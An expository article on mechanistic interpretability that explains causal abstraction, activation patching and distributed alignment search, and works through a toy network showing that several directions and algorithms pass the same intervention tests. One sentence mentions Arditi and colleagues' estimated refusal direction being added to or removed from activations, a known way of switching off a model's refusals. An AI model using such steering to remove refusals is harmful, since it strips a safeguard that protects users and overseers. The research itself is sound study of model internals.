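# Multiple valid causal abstractions of one computation and the absence of a preferred basis in linear algebra

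## What does it mean to say that a network carries out a particular algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the procedure the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. A typical claim is that a network performing a particular task compares the first two objects, stores the result along a particular direction in its first layer, and later uses that result to determine its answer. Researchers support such claims by overwriting the stored result and checking that the network's answer changes as it should under the claimed procedure. A known weakness of this test is that several procedures, or several directions, can pass it in the same network. This is partly because linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinate axes over another.

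Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number it computes and replace any of them, which nobody can do with a brain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a network. But those facts describe an enormous number of multiplications, and someone who had read them all still could not say what the network is doing. An explanation has to be simpler than the network and still true of it, so we need to define what it means for a simpler description to be true of a network.

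### Layers, activations and axes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers (a weight matrix), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input, and each entry belongs to one neuron. An activation with *n* entries is a vector, an arrow from the origin in *n*-dimensional space.

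Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so later layers can read what earlier ones added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of language models on this picture. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, reports that layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and that later layers read them from there. (A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from a few chosen directions.) A claim that a language model "represents" something is therefore often about a direction or a small subspace rather than a single neuron.

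Writing a vector as numbers requires axes. An activation's default axes are the neurons, so (3, 1) means 3 units along the first neuron's axis and 1 along the second's. If we turn both axes by 45 degrees, the vector stays the same but its coordinates become about (2.83, −1.41). A basis is a set of directions that can serve as axes, meaning that every vector is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Describing the same vectors with different axes is a change of basis, and a rotation is a change of basis that keeps lengths and angles.

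### Same answers, different workings

Psychologists have long used a task called hierarchical equality to test relational reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*). The answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, that is, if (*a*=*b*)=(*c*=*d*). For example, the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but False for (A, B, C, C). Here are two programs that solve the task.

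```
# pairwise program
same_left  = (a == b)
same_right = (c == d)
return same_left == same_right
```

```
# counting program
same_left  = (a == b)
mismatches = (a != b) + (c != d)
return mismatches != 1
```

A program's function is the table that pairs each input with its output, and these two programs have the same table. Its mechanism is how it produces the output, and the two mechanisms differ because the counting program computes `same_left` but never uses it. Testing more inputs will never reveal this difference, but changing a variable during the run will. For example, both programs return False on (A, A, B, C). If we stop each program after its first line and set `same_left` to False, the pairwise program compares two False values and returns True, while the counting program still finds one mismatch and returns False.

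Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a pair of circuits built on much the same plan. They also say that a part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. In the counting program, `same_left` carries the information, but the program doesn't use it.

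We can read either program as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule (its mechanism) that computes it from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and recomputes everything downstream. A neural network is also a causal model: its neurons are the variables, and its weights and ReLUs define the rules. Since both are causal models, we can ask whether the program is a faithful simplification of the network.

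The usual answer is causal abstraction. Take a network *N* and an algorithm *H*. Let τ be a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and ω a translation from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. Then *H* is a causal abstraction of *N* if, for every intervention *i* under consideration,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

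On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome. On the right, one translates the intervention and runs the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes the condition as one of order, where applying the detailed mechanisms and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the high-level mechanisms. If one intervenes only on the inputs and compares only the final outputs, the equation holds whenever the network and the algorithm give the same answers. It constrains the mechanism only through interventions on the variables between input and output.

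### One swap, worked through

A network small enough to check by hand shows how researchers test this. It follows a design by Geiger and colleagues, with inputs that are 0 or 1. The first layer has four neurons, ReLU(*a*−*b*), ReLU(*b*−*a*), ReLU(*c*−*d*) and ReLU(*d*−*c*). If *a* equals *b*, the first two neurons are both 0; if not, one of them is 1. Write *L* for the sum of those two neurons and *R* for the sum of the other two. The remaining layers compute

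$$y = |L-R| - 0.99\,(L+R),$$

and the network's answer counts as True when *y* is zero or less.

The hypothesis is that this network implements the pairwise program, with `same_left` in the first two neurons and `same_right` in the other two. To test it, we need to set `same_left` to False inside the network, which would normally require knowing which activations stand for False. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, avoids this by copying activations from another run. We run the network on a second input, called the source, for which `same_left` is False, and copy the first two neurons' activations into the run on the input under test, called the base.

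In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the left pair matches, and in the source input (0, 1, 1, 1), only the right pair does. When the pairwise program runs on the base with `same_left` taken from the source, it compares False with False and returns True. To carry out this program, the network must also return True under the corresponding intervention.

| Run | Left neurons | Right neurons | *y* | Answer |
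|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | False |
| Source (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Base with the source's left neurons | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1.98 | True |

It does, and the True in the last row cannot be the source's output carried over with the swap, because base and source each give False when run normally. A network wired like the counting program, with two neurons that hold `same_left` and feed into nothing, would still have output False, and the hypothesis would have failed.

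One success proves little, so researchers repeat the swap over many inputs and report the share that come out right. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set of inputs *X* and an algorithm with *k* variables to swap, each with its own source,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^{k+1}} \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b \mid s_1,\dots,s_k) = H(b \mid s_1,\dots,s_k)\,\big].$$

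Here *N*(*b* | *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) is the network's answer on base *b* after the swaps, *H*(*b* | *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swaps, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 0.5. If the base and sources are all the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

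The toy network scores 1 on all 256 pairs of base and source for `same_left`. Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand for the same task with three possible shapes, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 combinations when each variable takes its value from its own source. Their code confirms agreement in every case. For trained networks with continuous inputs or long texts, nobody can run every combination, so the reported figure comes from a sample.

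### Searching for the axes

In the toy network, specific neurons hold `same_left`. Training a real network by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights, usually produces neurons that each help hold several variables at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two hidden neurons. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, without error. It rotates the input by 20 degrees to get the values of the hidden neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and answers True if the result is positive.

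Suppose that *h*₁ stands for the first input and *h*₂ for the second. The base (0, 1) gives hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives the algorithm True AND True, so the network should answer True. But copying the source's *h*₁ into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is False. The hypothesis fails, although nothing is wrong with the algorithm. If the hidden vectors are first rotated back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 0.08 above the threshold, so the network answers True. The first test failed only because it swapped values along the neurons' own axes, a choice that Geiger and colleagues call arbitrary.

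Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the hunt for the right axes. One picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm may occupy. Each intervention then takes the layer's activation on the base and on the sources, multiplies all of them by a rotation matrix *R*, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the sources, and multiplies by the inverse of *R* to return to the neurons' axes. With one source, and with *P* as the operation that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the layer ends up holding

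$$h' = R^{-1}\big(R\,h_{\text{base}} - P R\,h_{\text{base}} + P R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

The rest of the network then runs from there. At first *R* is arbitrary and the answers are mostly wrong. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to bring the network's answers after the swap closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay frozen.

DAS learns an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) define it as an invertible function on each layer's activations, whose output is then divided into separate blocks, one for each variable and one for whatever is left over. If the function leaves the activations unchanged, the map assigns whole neurons to variables. DAS allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear functions.

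Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested DAS on a network with three ReLU layers that had learned hierarchical equality and answered correctly even on objects absent from its training data. They compared three algorithms: the pairwise program, one that computes only `same_left` as an intermediate step, and one that stores the first object and does all the computation at the end. In the first layer, with 16 neurons and 8 coordinates per variable, the pairwise program reached an IIA of 1.00, the left-only algorithm 0.90, and the one that stores the first object 0.52, which is about chance. The pairwise program scored much lower when variables were assigned to whole neurons, with 0.60 for the best alignment in a brute-force search and 0.73 for the neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation. By the second layer, the pairwise score had fallen to 0.57. All these figures are the best of three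 runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they are biased upward.

The score of 0.90 is odd because, in that configuration, a perfect map for the pairwise program already contains a perfect map for the left-only algorithm. The pairwise program's two variables use all 16 coordinates, so the left-only map can keep the same rotation and swap only the left block. The score is probably below 1 because of the search, not the network, so a low DAS score is weaker evidence against an algorithm than it seems.

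High scores also need checking, because DAS trains the rotation on the same quantity it reports. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task. No rotation raised the score in small networks, but the score did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The results from small networks support this conclusion, but those from wide networks support it less well, because DAS found directions that steer the output of a network that had never learned the task.

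### What a perfect score licenses

The 2023 paper concludes from the result on hierarchical equality that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". An IIA of 1 by itself supports only the narrower claim that, under this alignment map, the network and the algorithm gave the same output after every interchange intervention in the test. The test compares only final outputs, and every value it inserts comes from an input that was actually run.

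The claim that a network carries out an algorithm is also a claim that some map exists under which the algorithm fits. Other algorithms may score just as high, and in some cases they must. An algorithm with no intermediate variables, just a table of inputs and outputs, fits every network that solves the task, because there are no intermediate values to swap. The left-only algorithm fits wherever the pairwise program fits, because it is the same algorithm with one variable left out. These cases are harmless because the algorithms differ in their level of detail but do not conflict.

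A second experiment in the same paper used BERT, a language model, trained further to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. In the ninth layer, DAS found a block of 256 coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside that block with a second rotation and found that part of it behaved like the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that the block held two separate word identities and did not encode the entailment relation. The hierarchical equality network had also passed the original test perfectly, but the same follow-up on it scored 0.51, no better than guessing, so the conclusion that it encoded the equality relation still stood.

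*Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024), an introduction to the method, says that a task may have many valid candidate causal models and presents DAS as the way to find which ones match the network. DAS can do this when only one of them scores well. But the definition of causal abstraction allows two algorithms that contradict each other to both score 1 in the same network, each under its own alignment map.

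## How can one small network be said to copy its input in several ways?

A linear network with only three hidden units can pass the intervention test in more than one place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built such a network, which returns whatever number it receives. The algorithm under test stores the input in a variable *X* and then outputs *X*. The alignment map can vary, and here it is the choice of which direction in the hidden layer stands for *X*.

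### Two patches that both give 5

The network multiplies its input *x* by three weights to get three hidden activations, and its output is a weighted sum of those:

$$h = x\,w_1, \qquad y = w_2\cdot h, \qquad w_1=(1,0,1), \qquad w_2=(0,2,1).$$

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. An input of 1 gives the hidden activation (1, 0, 1) and the output 0×1 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5.

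With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, patching a direction that stands for *X* should make the network output 5. The third unit is the natural candidate, since its input and output weights are both 1. Copying its value from the source turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Copying the first unit gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, because that unit's output weight is 0. The second unit is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing.

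Write *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ for the axes of the three units. Makelov and colleagues also patch along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has length 1 and points halfway between *e*₁ and *e*₂. An activation's value along such a direction is its dot product with it, so for a single direction the DAS swap reduces to a shift of the base along *v*:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

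Along *v*, the base has the value 1/√2 and the source has 5/√2. The difference is 4/√2, and 4/√2 times *v* is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base's hidden layer gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although its third unit still holds 1. The same happens for any base *x* and source *x*′. The patch along *v* sets the hidden layer to ((*x*+*x*′)/2, (*x*′−*x*)/2, *x*), and the output is (*x*′−*x*) + *x* = *x*′. So *e*₃ and *v* both have an IIA of 1 over every possible pair of inputs.

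### Disconnected and dormant directions

Neither half of *v* could do this alone. Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if changing the activation along it never changes the output. The first unit's axis, *e*₁, is disconnected. They call a direction dormant if patching it with values from real inputs barely changes the output, but some other value would change it substantially. The second unit's axis, *e*₂, is dormant because the activation along it is 0 on every input, but setting that activation to 1 would raise the output by 2.

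A patch along a direction works only if the activation along that direction differs between base and source, and moving along it can change the output. *e*₁ meets only the first requirement and *e*₂ only the second, but *v* meets both. The difference between base and source along *v* comes entirely from *e*₁, but the patch moves the activation along *v*, which shifts both the first and second units by 2. The output layer is unaffected by the shift in the first unit and doubles the shift in the second, so the output rises from 1 to 5.

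The effect depends on the proportions in which the direction mixes *e*₁ and *e*₂. For a direction in their plane at an angle α to *e*₁, the gap between base and source is proportional to cos α, and the share of the movement that goes into *e*₂ is proportional to sin α. Makelov and colleagues prove that, for any perpendicular pair of a disconnected and a strictly constant dormant direction, the effect is strongest when the two have equal weight. In this network the output is *x* + (*x*′−*x*) sin 2α, which reaches *x*′ only when α is 45 degrees.

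The patch moves the output all the way to 5 because the output layer gives the second unit a weight of 2. With a weight of 1, the best mixture would move the output halfway, to 3. With a weight of 4, the output would reach 5 at both 15 and 75 degrees and exceed it in between. In all these cases, the network would copy its input perfectly when run without a patch, because the second unit would always be 0.

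### Every direction that passes

The same calculation works for any direction in the hidden layer. The rule below and its consequences are derived here from the patching formula and are not results in Makelov and colleagues' paper.

Let *v* now be any direction of length 1. Since the hidden activation is always *x* times *w*₁, the gap between source and base along *v* is (*x*′−*x*)(*v*·*w*₁). Moving the activation by that amount along *v* changes the output by the same amount times *v*·*w*₂. The patched network therefore outputs

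$$y = x + (x'-x)\,(v\cdot w_1)(v\cdot w_2),$$

and the patch succeeds exactly when

$$(v\cdot w_1)(v\cdot w_2) = 1.$$

The factor *v*·*w*₁ measures how strongly the input writes to the direction, and *v*·*w*₂ measures how strongly the output reads from it. A direction is disconnected if *v*·*w*₂ = 0, and dormant if *v*·*w*₁ = 0 and *v*·*w*₂ is nonzero. Here is the rule applied to seven directions, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input.

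| Direction | *v*·*w*₁ | *v*·*w*₂ | Hidden layer after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ = (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *e*₂ = (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *e*₃ = (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| *w*₁/√2 = (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| *w*₂/√5 = (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.45 | 2.24 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
| (8, 4, 1)/9 | 1 | 1 | (4.56, 1.78, 1.44) | 5 |

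The condition does not depend on the inputs *x* and *x*′, so a direction that passes on one pair of different inputs passes on every such pair. Testing more pairs would therefore not distinguish any of the last five rows from one another.

If *v* is *w*₁ or *w*₂ scaled to length 1, the product in the rule equals *w*₁·*w*₂. The network copies its input because *w*₁·*w*₂ = 1, so both directions pass. Patching along *w*₁ produces (5, 0, 5), the activation the network has when its input is 5. No other passing direction does this. The first and third units are equal on every real input, so the network never produces (1, 0, 5), the result of patching along *e*₃, or (3, 2, 1) on its own. Patching along *w*₂ makes the smallest change to the activation that can bring the output to 5, a distance of 1.79, compared with 4 for *e*₃ and 5.66 for *w*₁.

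There are infinitely many others. For a direction proportional to (*a*, *b*, *c*), the condition simplifies to

$$(a-b)^2 = c\,(a+2b).$$

We can pick almost any *a* and *b* and solve for *c*. For example, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 give *c* = 1/4, which is the direction (8, 4, 1) in the table. Each ratio of *a* to *b* gives one passing direction, and the ratio with *a*+2*b* = 0 corresponds to *e*₃ itself. Together these directions form the surface of an elliptical cone around the direction midway between *w*₁ and *w*₂. Directions inside the cone overshoot (the middle one gives 9.32), and directions outside it fall short.

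If a search such as DAS minimises the difference between the patched output and *x*′, the error is zero everywhere on this loop. Gradient descent will therefore settle wherever it first reaches the loop, which depends on the random rotation it started from.

The loop exists because *w*₁ and *w*₂ point in different directions, about 72 degrees apart. If they were parallel and the network still copied its input, the product in the rule would be the squared cosine of the angle between *v* and *w*₁. That equals 1 only when *v* lies along *w*₁, so exactly one direction would pass. In a linear copying network of this kind, the test has a unique answer only if the output layer reads along the direction the input layer writes to. Otherwise there are two answers with two hidden units and a loop of answers with three, and each further unit adds a dimension to the set.

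### The same network as x − x + x

From here on, *v* again means (1, 1, 0)/√2. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the group that developed DAS, took up the example in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments* (2024). They describe the hidden layer with *v* as its first axis, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 as its second and *e*₃ as its third. This rotates the first two axes by 45 degrees and leaves the third unchanged.

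In these coordinates the weights into the hidden layer are (1/√2, −1/√2, 1) and the weights out of it are (√2, √2, 1). Multiplying them term by term gives

$$y = \sqrt2\cdot\frac{x}{\sqrt2} \;-\; \sqrt2\cdot\frac{x}{\sqrt2} \;+\; x \;=\; x - x + x.$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the two factors in each of the first two terms the other way round, which leaves the products unchanged.)

In this version, the network has three active units that each carry *x* up to a constant. Two add it to the output and the third subtracts it. In the original version, one unit carries the signal, one has no effect on the output and one never activates. Both descriptions are correct, and they predict the same output for every input.

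If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the first rotated unit gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and patching the third gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Both patches work because the other two terms keep their base values and cancel, so *X* can stand for either unit.

Patching the second rotated unit gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. This doesn't match the algorithm that outputs *X*, but it exactly matches another algorithm, which stores the input in *X* and outputs 2*x* − *X*. The second algorithm also copies its input, since *X* equals *x* unless someone intervenes. If an intervention increases *X*, the output rises in the first algorithm and falls in the second. Yet each algorithm has an IIA of 1 in this network, along its own direction.

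### Patching two directions at once

*v* and *e*₃ both pass, but this alone does not show that the network stores *x* twice. We can test whether it does by patching both at once. Here are all the combinations of rotated units.

| Rotated units copied from the source | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 1 + 1 | 1 |
| First (*v*) | 5 − 1 + 1 | 5 |
| Second | 1 − 5 + 1 | −3 |
| Third (*e*₃) | 1 − 1 + 5 | 5 |
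| First and second | 5 − 5 + 1 | 1 |
| Second and third | 1 − 5 + 5 | 1 |
| First and third | 5 − 1 + 5 | 9 |
| All three | 5 − 5 + 5 | 5 |

If the network held a copy of *x* in *v* and a backup in *e*₃, replacing both with the value for 5 should give 5. It gives 9, which neither input produces.

In the algorithm under test, the whole effect of the input on the output passes through *X*. If *X* is *v*, then once *v* has the value for 5, changing *e*₃ should not affect the output. But copying *e*₃ as well moves the output from 5 to 9. The same argument works with the two directions exchanged, so the 9 counts equally against both claims if each is taken to mean that its direction is the only route. Patching *v* alone does not reveal the problem, because it leaves *e*₃ at its base value, where it exactly cancels the subtracted term. Each successful patch shows only that changing this direction,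 with the rest of the layer kept as it was in the base run, has the effect of changing *x*.

The subtracted term appears whenever two perpendicular directions pass in this network, not only in the rotation that Wu and colleagues chose. For any three perpendicular axes, the products (*v*·*w*₁)(*v*·*w*₂) must add up to 1, because patching all three axes replaces the entire activation and so must give *x*′. The two directions that pass contribute 2 to that sum, which leaves −1 for the third. Patching those two together therefore gives 9, and the remaining axis subtracts a copy of *x*.

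The fifth row of the table shows that patching the first and second rotated units together, which is the same as patching the network's original first and second units, has no effect on the output. A direction that passes perfectly can therefore lie inside a plane that has no effect when patched as a whole. Makelov and colleagues similarly describe how the sum and the difference of a disconnected direction and a dormant direction give two directions whose contributions cancel, and how patching only one of them breaks the cancellation.

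### Exchanging the roles of v and e₃

In the original coordinates, *e*₃ seems to be the direction that really carries the signal, and *v* seems to be a combination of two directions the network doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues regard patches like the one along *v* as illusory in real language models, but Wu and colleagues dispute this. For the toy network, Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distinction between disconnected, dormant and faithful directions is "artificial", and they show why in an appendix.

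The appendix uses *v* as the first axis, (1, −1, 2)/√6 as the second and (1, −1, −1)/√3 as the third, apart from a change of sign in the last two. With these axes, an input *x* produces the hidden values

$$\left(\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2},\; \sqrt{\tfrac32}\,x,\; 0\right),$$

and the output is √2 times the first value minus √3 times the third. As Makelov and colleagues observe, *v* has taken over the role of *e*₃, since it receives the input and passes it to the output. The second axis varies with the input but has no weight in the output, so it is disconnected. The third is 0 on every input but has a weight of −√3, so it is dormant.

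Now *e*₃ is the mixture, equal to 0.82 times the disconnected axis minus 0.58 times the dormant one, with no component along *v*. In these coordinates, patching along *e*₃ moves the hidden layer from (0.71, 1.22, 0) to (0.71, 4.49, −2.31). The *v* coordinate keeps its base-run value, while the dormant axis takes a value it never has on real inputs and adds 4 to the output. This matches our account of *v* in the original coordinates with the two directions exchanged, except that *e*₃ is not an equal mixture. An equal mixture of these two axes would overshoot slightly, giving an output of 5.24.

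Other axes give other descriptions. The last row of the table below uses the perpendicular directions (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which neither paper uses.

| Axes | Output as a sum over the three axes | Output after patching each axis alone |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own units | 0 + 0 + *x* | 1, 1, 5 |
| Wu and colleagues' rotation | *x* − *x* + *x* | 5, −3, 5 |
| Makelov and colleagues' rotation | *x* + 0 + 0 | 5, 1, 1 |
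| (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 | 0 + *x*/3 + 2*x*/3 | 1, 2.33, 3.67 |

In the last row no single axis passes, and the network is most naturally described as spreading *x* over two units, with twice as much in one as in the other. So the same weights can be described as storing *x* in one place, as storing it twice and subtracting it once, or as dividing it unevenly between two places. The three original units are not a preferred basis here because the network is linear, so no operation acts on each unit separately. Makelov and colleagues think the distinction is more meaningful in a real transformer, where a rotation like theirs would have to mix activations from different components, such as the residual stream and the layers that read from it.

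### What Wu and colleagues conclude

Wu and colleagues present the example as one network with several causal abstractions. They call the original and rotated versions "behaviorally identical yet structurally different", and a researcher looking for *x* could align it with the third unit of the original version or the first unit of the rotated one. They conclude that causal abstraction can show only that the interventions tried fail to tell a network and an algorithm apart, not that the two have the same structure.

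They suggest that aligning more of the network with the algorithm could separate some of the candidates. For example, patching the second unit gives 1 in the original version and −3 in the rotated one. But the two patches act on different directions of the same hidden layer, so both results are true of the same network and cannot show which version describes it correctly. An algorithm with three variables that computes *X*₁ − *X*₂ + *X*₃ matches every row of the joint patching table in the rotated coordinates, and an algorithm that computes 2*X*₂ + *X*₃, with *X*₂ always 0, also matches every row in the original ones.

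Choosing the algorithm with the subtraction still doesn't determine its axes. The algorithm fits *v*, (2, −2, 1)/3 and (−1, 1, 4)/√18 just as well as the axes that Wu and colleagues used, because the three products are again 1, −1 and 1.

They expect the problem to persist in larger models, where several distinct and fully correct abstractions are likely to exist even after more exhaustive alignment. They also expect accurate matches to be more common when the network is complex and the algorithm is simple. The paper does not prove either expectation, but the toy network is consistent with the second, because an algorithm's single variable can be matched to any direction in a whole loop of directions in a three-unit layer. Wu and colleagues connect the possibility of multiple abstractions to the foundations of causal abstraction and to the lack of preferred bases in linear algebra.

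## Why does linear algebra prefer no basis, and what in a network does?

No set of axes was better than another in the copying network because only multiplication and addition take place between its two layers. The same holds wherever one linear map feeds directly into another. Suppose one layer computes *h* = *W*₁*x* and the next computes *y* = *W*₂*h*. Take any invertible matrix *A* (one whose effect a second matrix, *A*⁻¹, undoes) and put both between the layers:

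$$y = W_2W_1x = (W_2A^{-1})(A\,W_1)\,x.$$

A network with the weights *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ gives the same output as the original on every input, but its hidden activation is *Ah* instead of *h*. If the first layer has a bias, multiplying the bias by *A* too keeps the outputs equal. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, shows this.

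For a hidden layer with 768 entries, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, *A* has 768² = 589,824 free numbers. A rotation has one angle for each pair of axes, or 768·767/2 = 294,528 in total. The other 295,296 numbers describe stretching and shearing, which change lengths and angles. For example, the matrix that keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) takes two perpendicular directions to two that are 45 degrees apart. It is as valid a change of basis as any rotation.

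Linear algebra alone doesn't determine which directions are perpendicular. That requires an inner product, a rule that assigns a number *u*ᵀ*Mv* to every pair of vectors *u* and *v*, where *M* is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Two vectors are perpendicular if this number is 0. The ordinary dot product is the case where *M* is the identity matrix. In 768 dimensions, *M* has 295,296 free entries, which equals the number of free parameters in a general change of basis minus the number in a rotation.

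### What a patch assumes about the rest of the layer

Patching a subspace changes one part of an activation and keeps the rest, so one has to say what the rest is. With *h* from the base run and *h*′ from the source run, the general form is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + P\,(h'-h),$$

where *P* is a projection, a matrix that has the same effect applied twice as applied once. Two choices determine *P*: the subspace it maps onto, and a complement, which contains the directions it sends to zero. If the complement isn't perpendicular to the subspace, the projection is slanted.

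Suppose the base activation is (1, 1), the source activation is (3, 5), and we patch the direction (1, 0). With the perpendicular complement (0, 1), we copy the source's first coordinate into the base and get (3, 1). With (1, 1) as the complement, the base is 0(1, 0) + 1(1, 1) and the source is −2(1, 0) + 5(1, 1). Patching replaces the base's coefficient of 0 on (1, 0) with the source's −2, which gives −2(1, 0) + 1(1, 1) = (−1, 1). Both patches use the same direction and the same two runs, but the first raises the base's first coordinate by 2 and the second lowers it by 2.

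Makelov and colleagues define a subspace patch as one that leaves the orthogonal part unchanged, and DAS, which learns a rotation, tries only such patches. But if *P* is an orthogonal projection in one network, the matching projection in the equivalent network with activation *Ah* is *APA*⁻¹, which is usually not orthogonal. Two researchers can therefore run orthogonal patches on corresponding directions in two networks with identical behaviour and make different interventions. In the three-unit network, a non-orthogonal patch can make the dormant second unit pass. If we add to that unit the change in the sum of half the first unit and the second unit, (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1) and the output is 5.

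Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe a related confusion between vectors that are added to activations and probes that read properties off them. Under the change of basis *A*, an added vector *v* becomes *Av*. A probe is a list of weights *w* that reads a property off an activation *h* as *w*·*h*, and it must become *A*⁻ᵀ*w* (the inverse, transposed) to give the same reading. Code stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers compare them by cosine (the dot product divided by both norms) or add probe weights to activations. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns probes into vectors consistently under every *A* sends every probe to zero. A useful conversion needs an inner product.

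Arditi and colleagues estimated a single direction for a model's refusals. In some runs they added the estimated vector to activations, and in others they removed it by projection. Only the removal requires a notion of perpendicularity, because one has to decide which part of the activation to keep.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

Training a language model doesn't supply an inner product either, at least for its last step. In that step, the model turns a text *x* into a context vector λ(*x*) and gives each possible next word *y*, which has a word vector γ(*y*), a probability proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observe that for any invertible matrix *A* and constant vector β, replacing every γ with *A*γ + β and every λ with *A*⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.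 The β term adds the same amount to every word's score, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The training loss depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it is the same for every choice of *A*.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. English versus French is separable from male versus female, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but it is not separable from English versus Russian. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions for any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

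Finding it by locating hundreds of concepts would be impractical, so they add an assumption: for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads to a simple candidate,

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C = u^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v,$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much they vary along each direction. Unlike the dot product, this quantity survives every change of basis. If *u* and *v* become *Au* and *Av*, the covariance becomes *A*Cov(γ)*A*ᵀ, and the factors of *A* cancel.

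The proposal does not fully determine the inner product. An inner product in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d*+1)/2 unknowns, and perpendicularity puts *d*(*d*−1)/2 conditions on them, which leaves *d* numbers free. Park and colleagues set these numbers to 1 and say that they have no principle for doing so.

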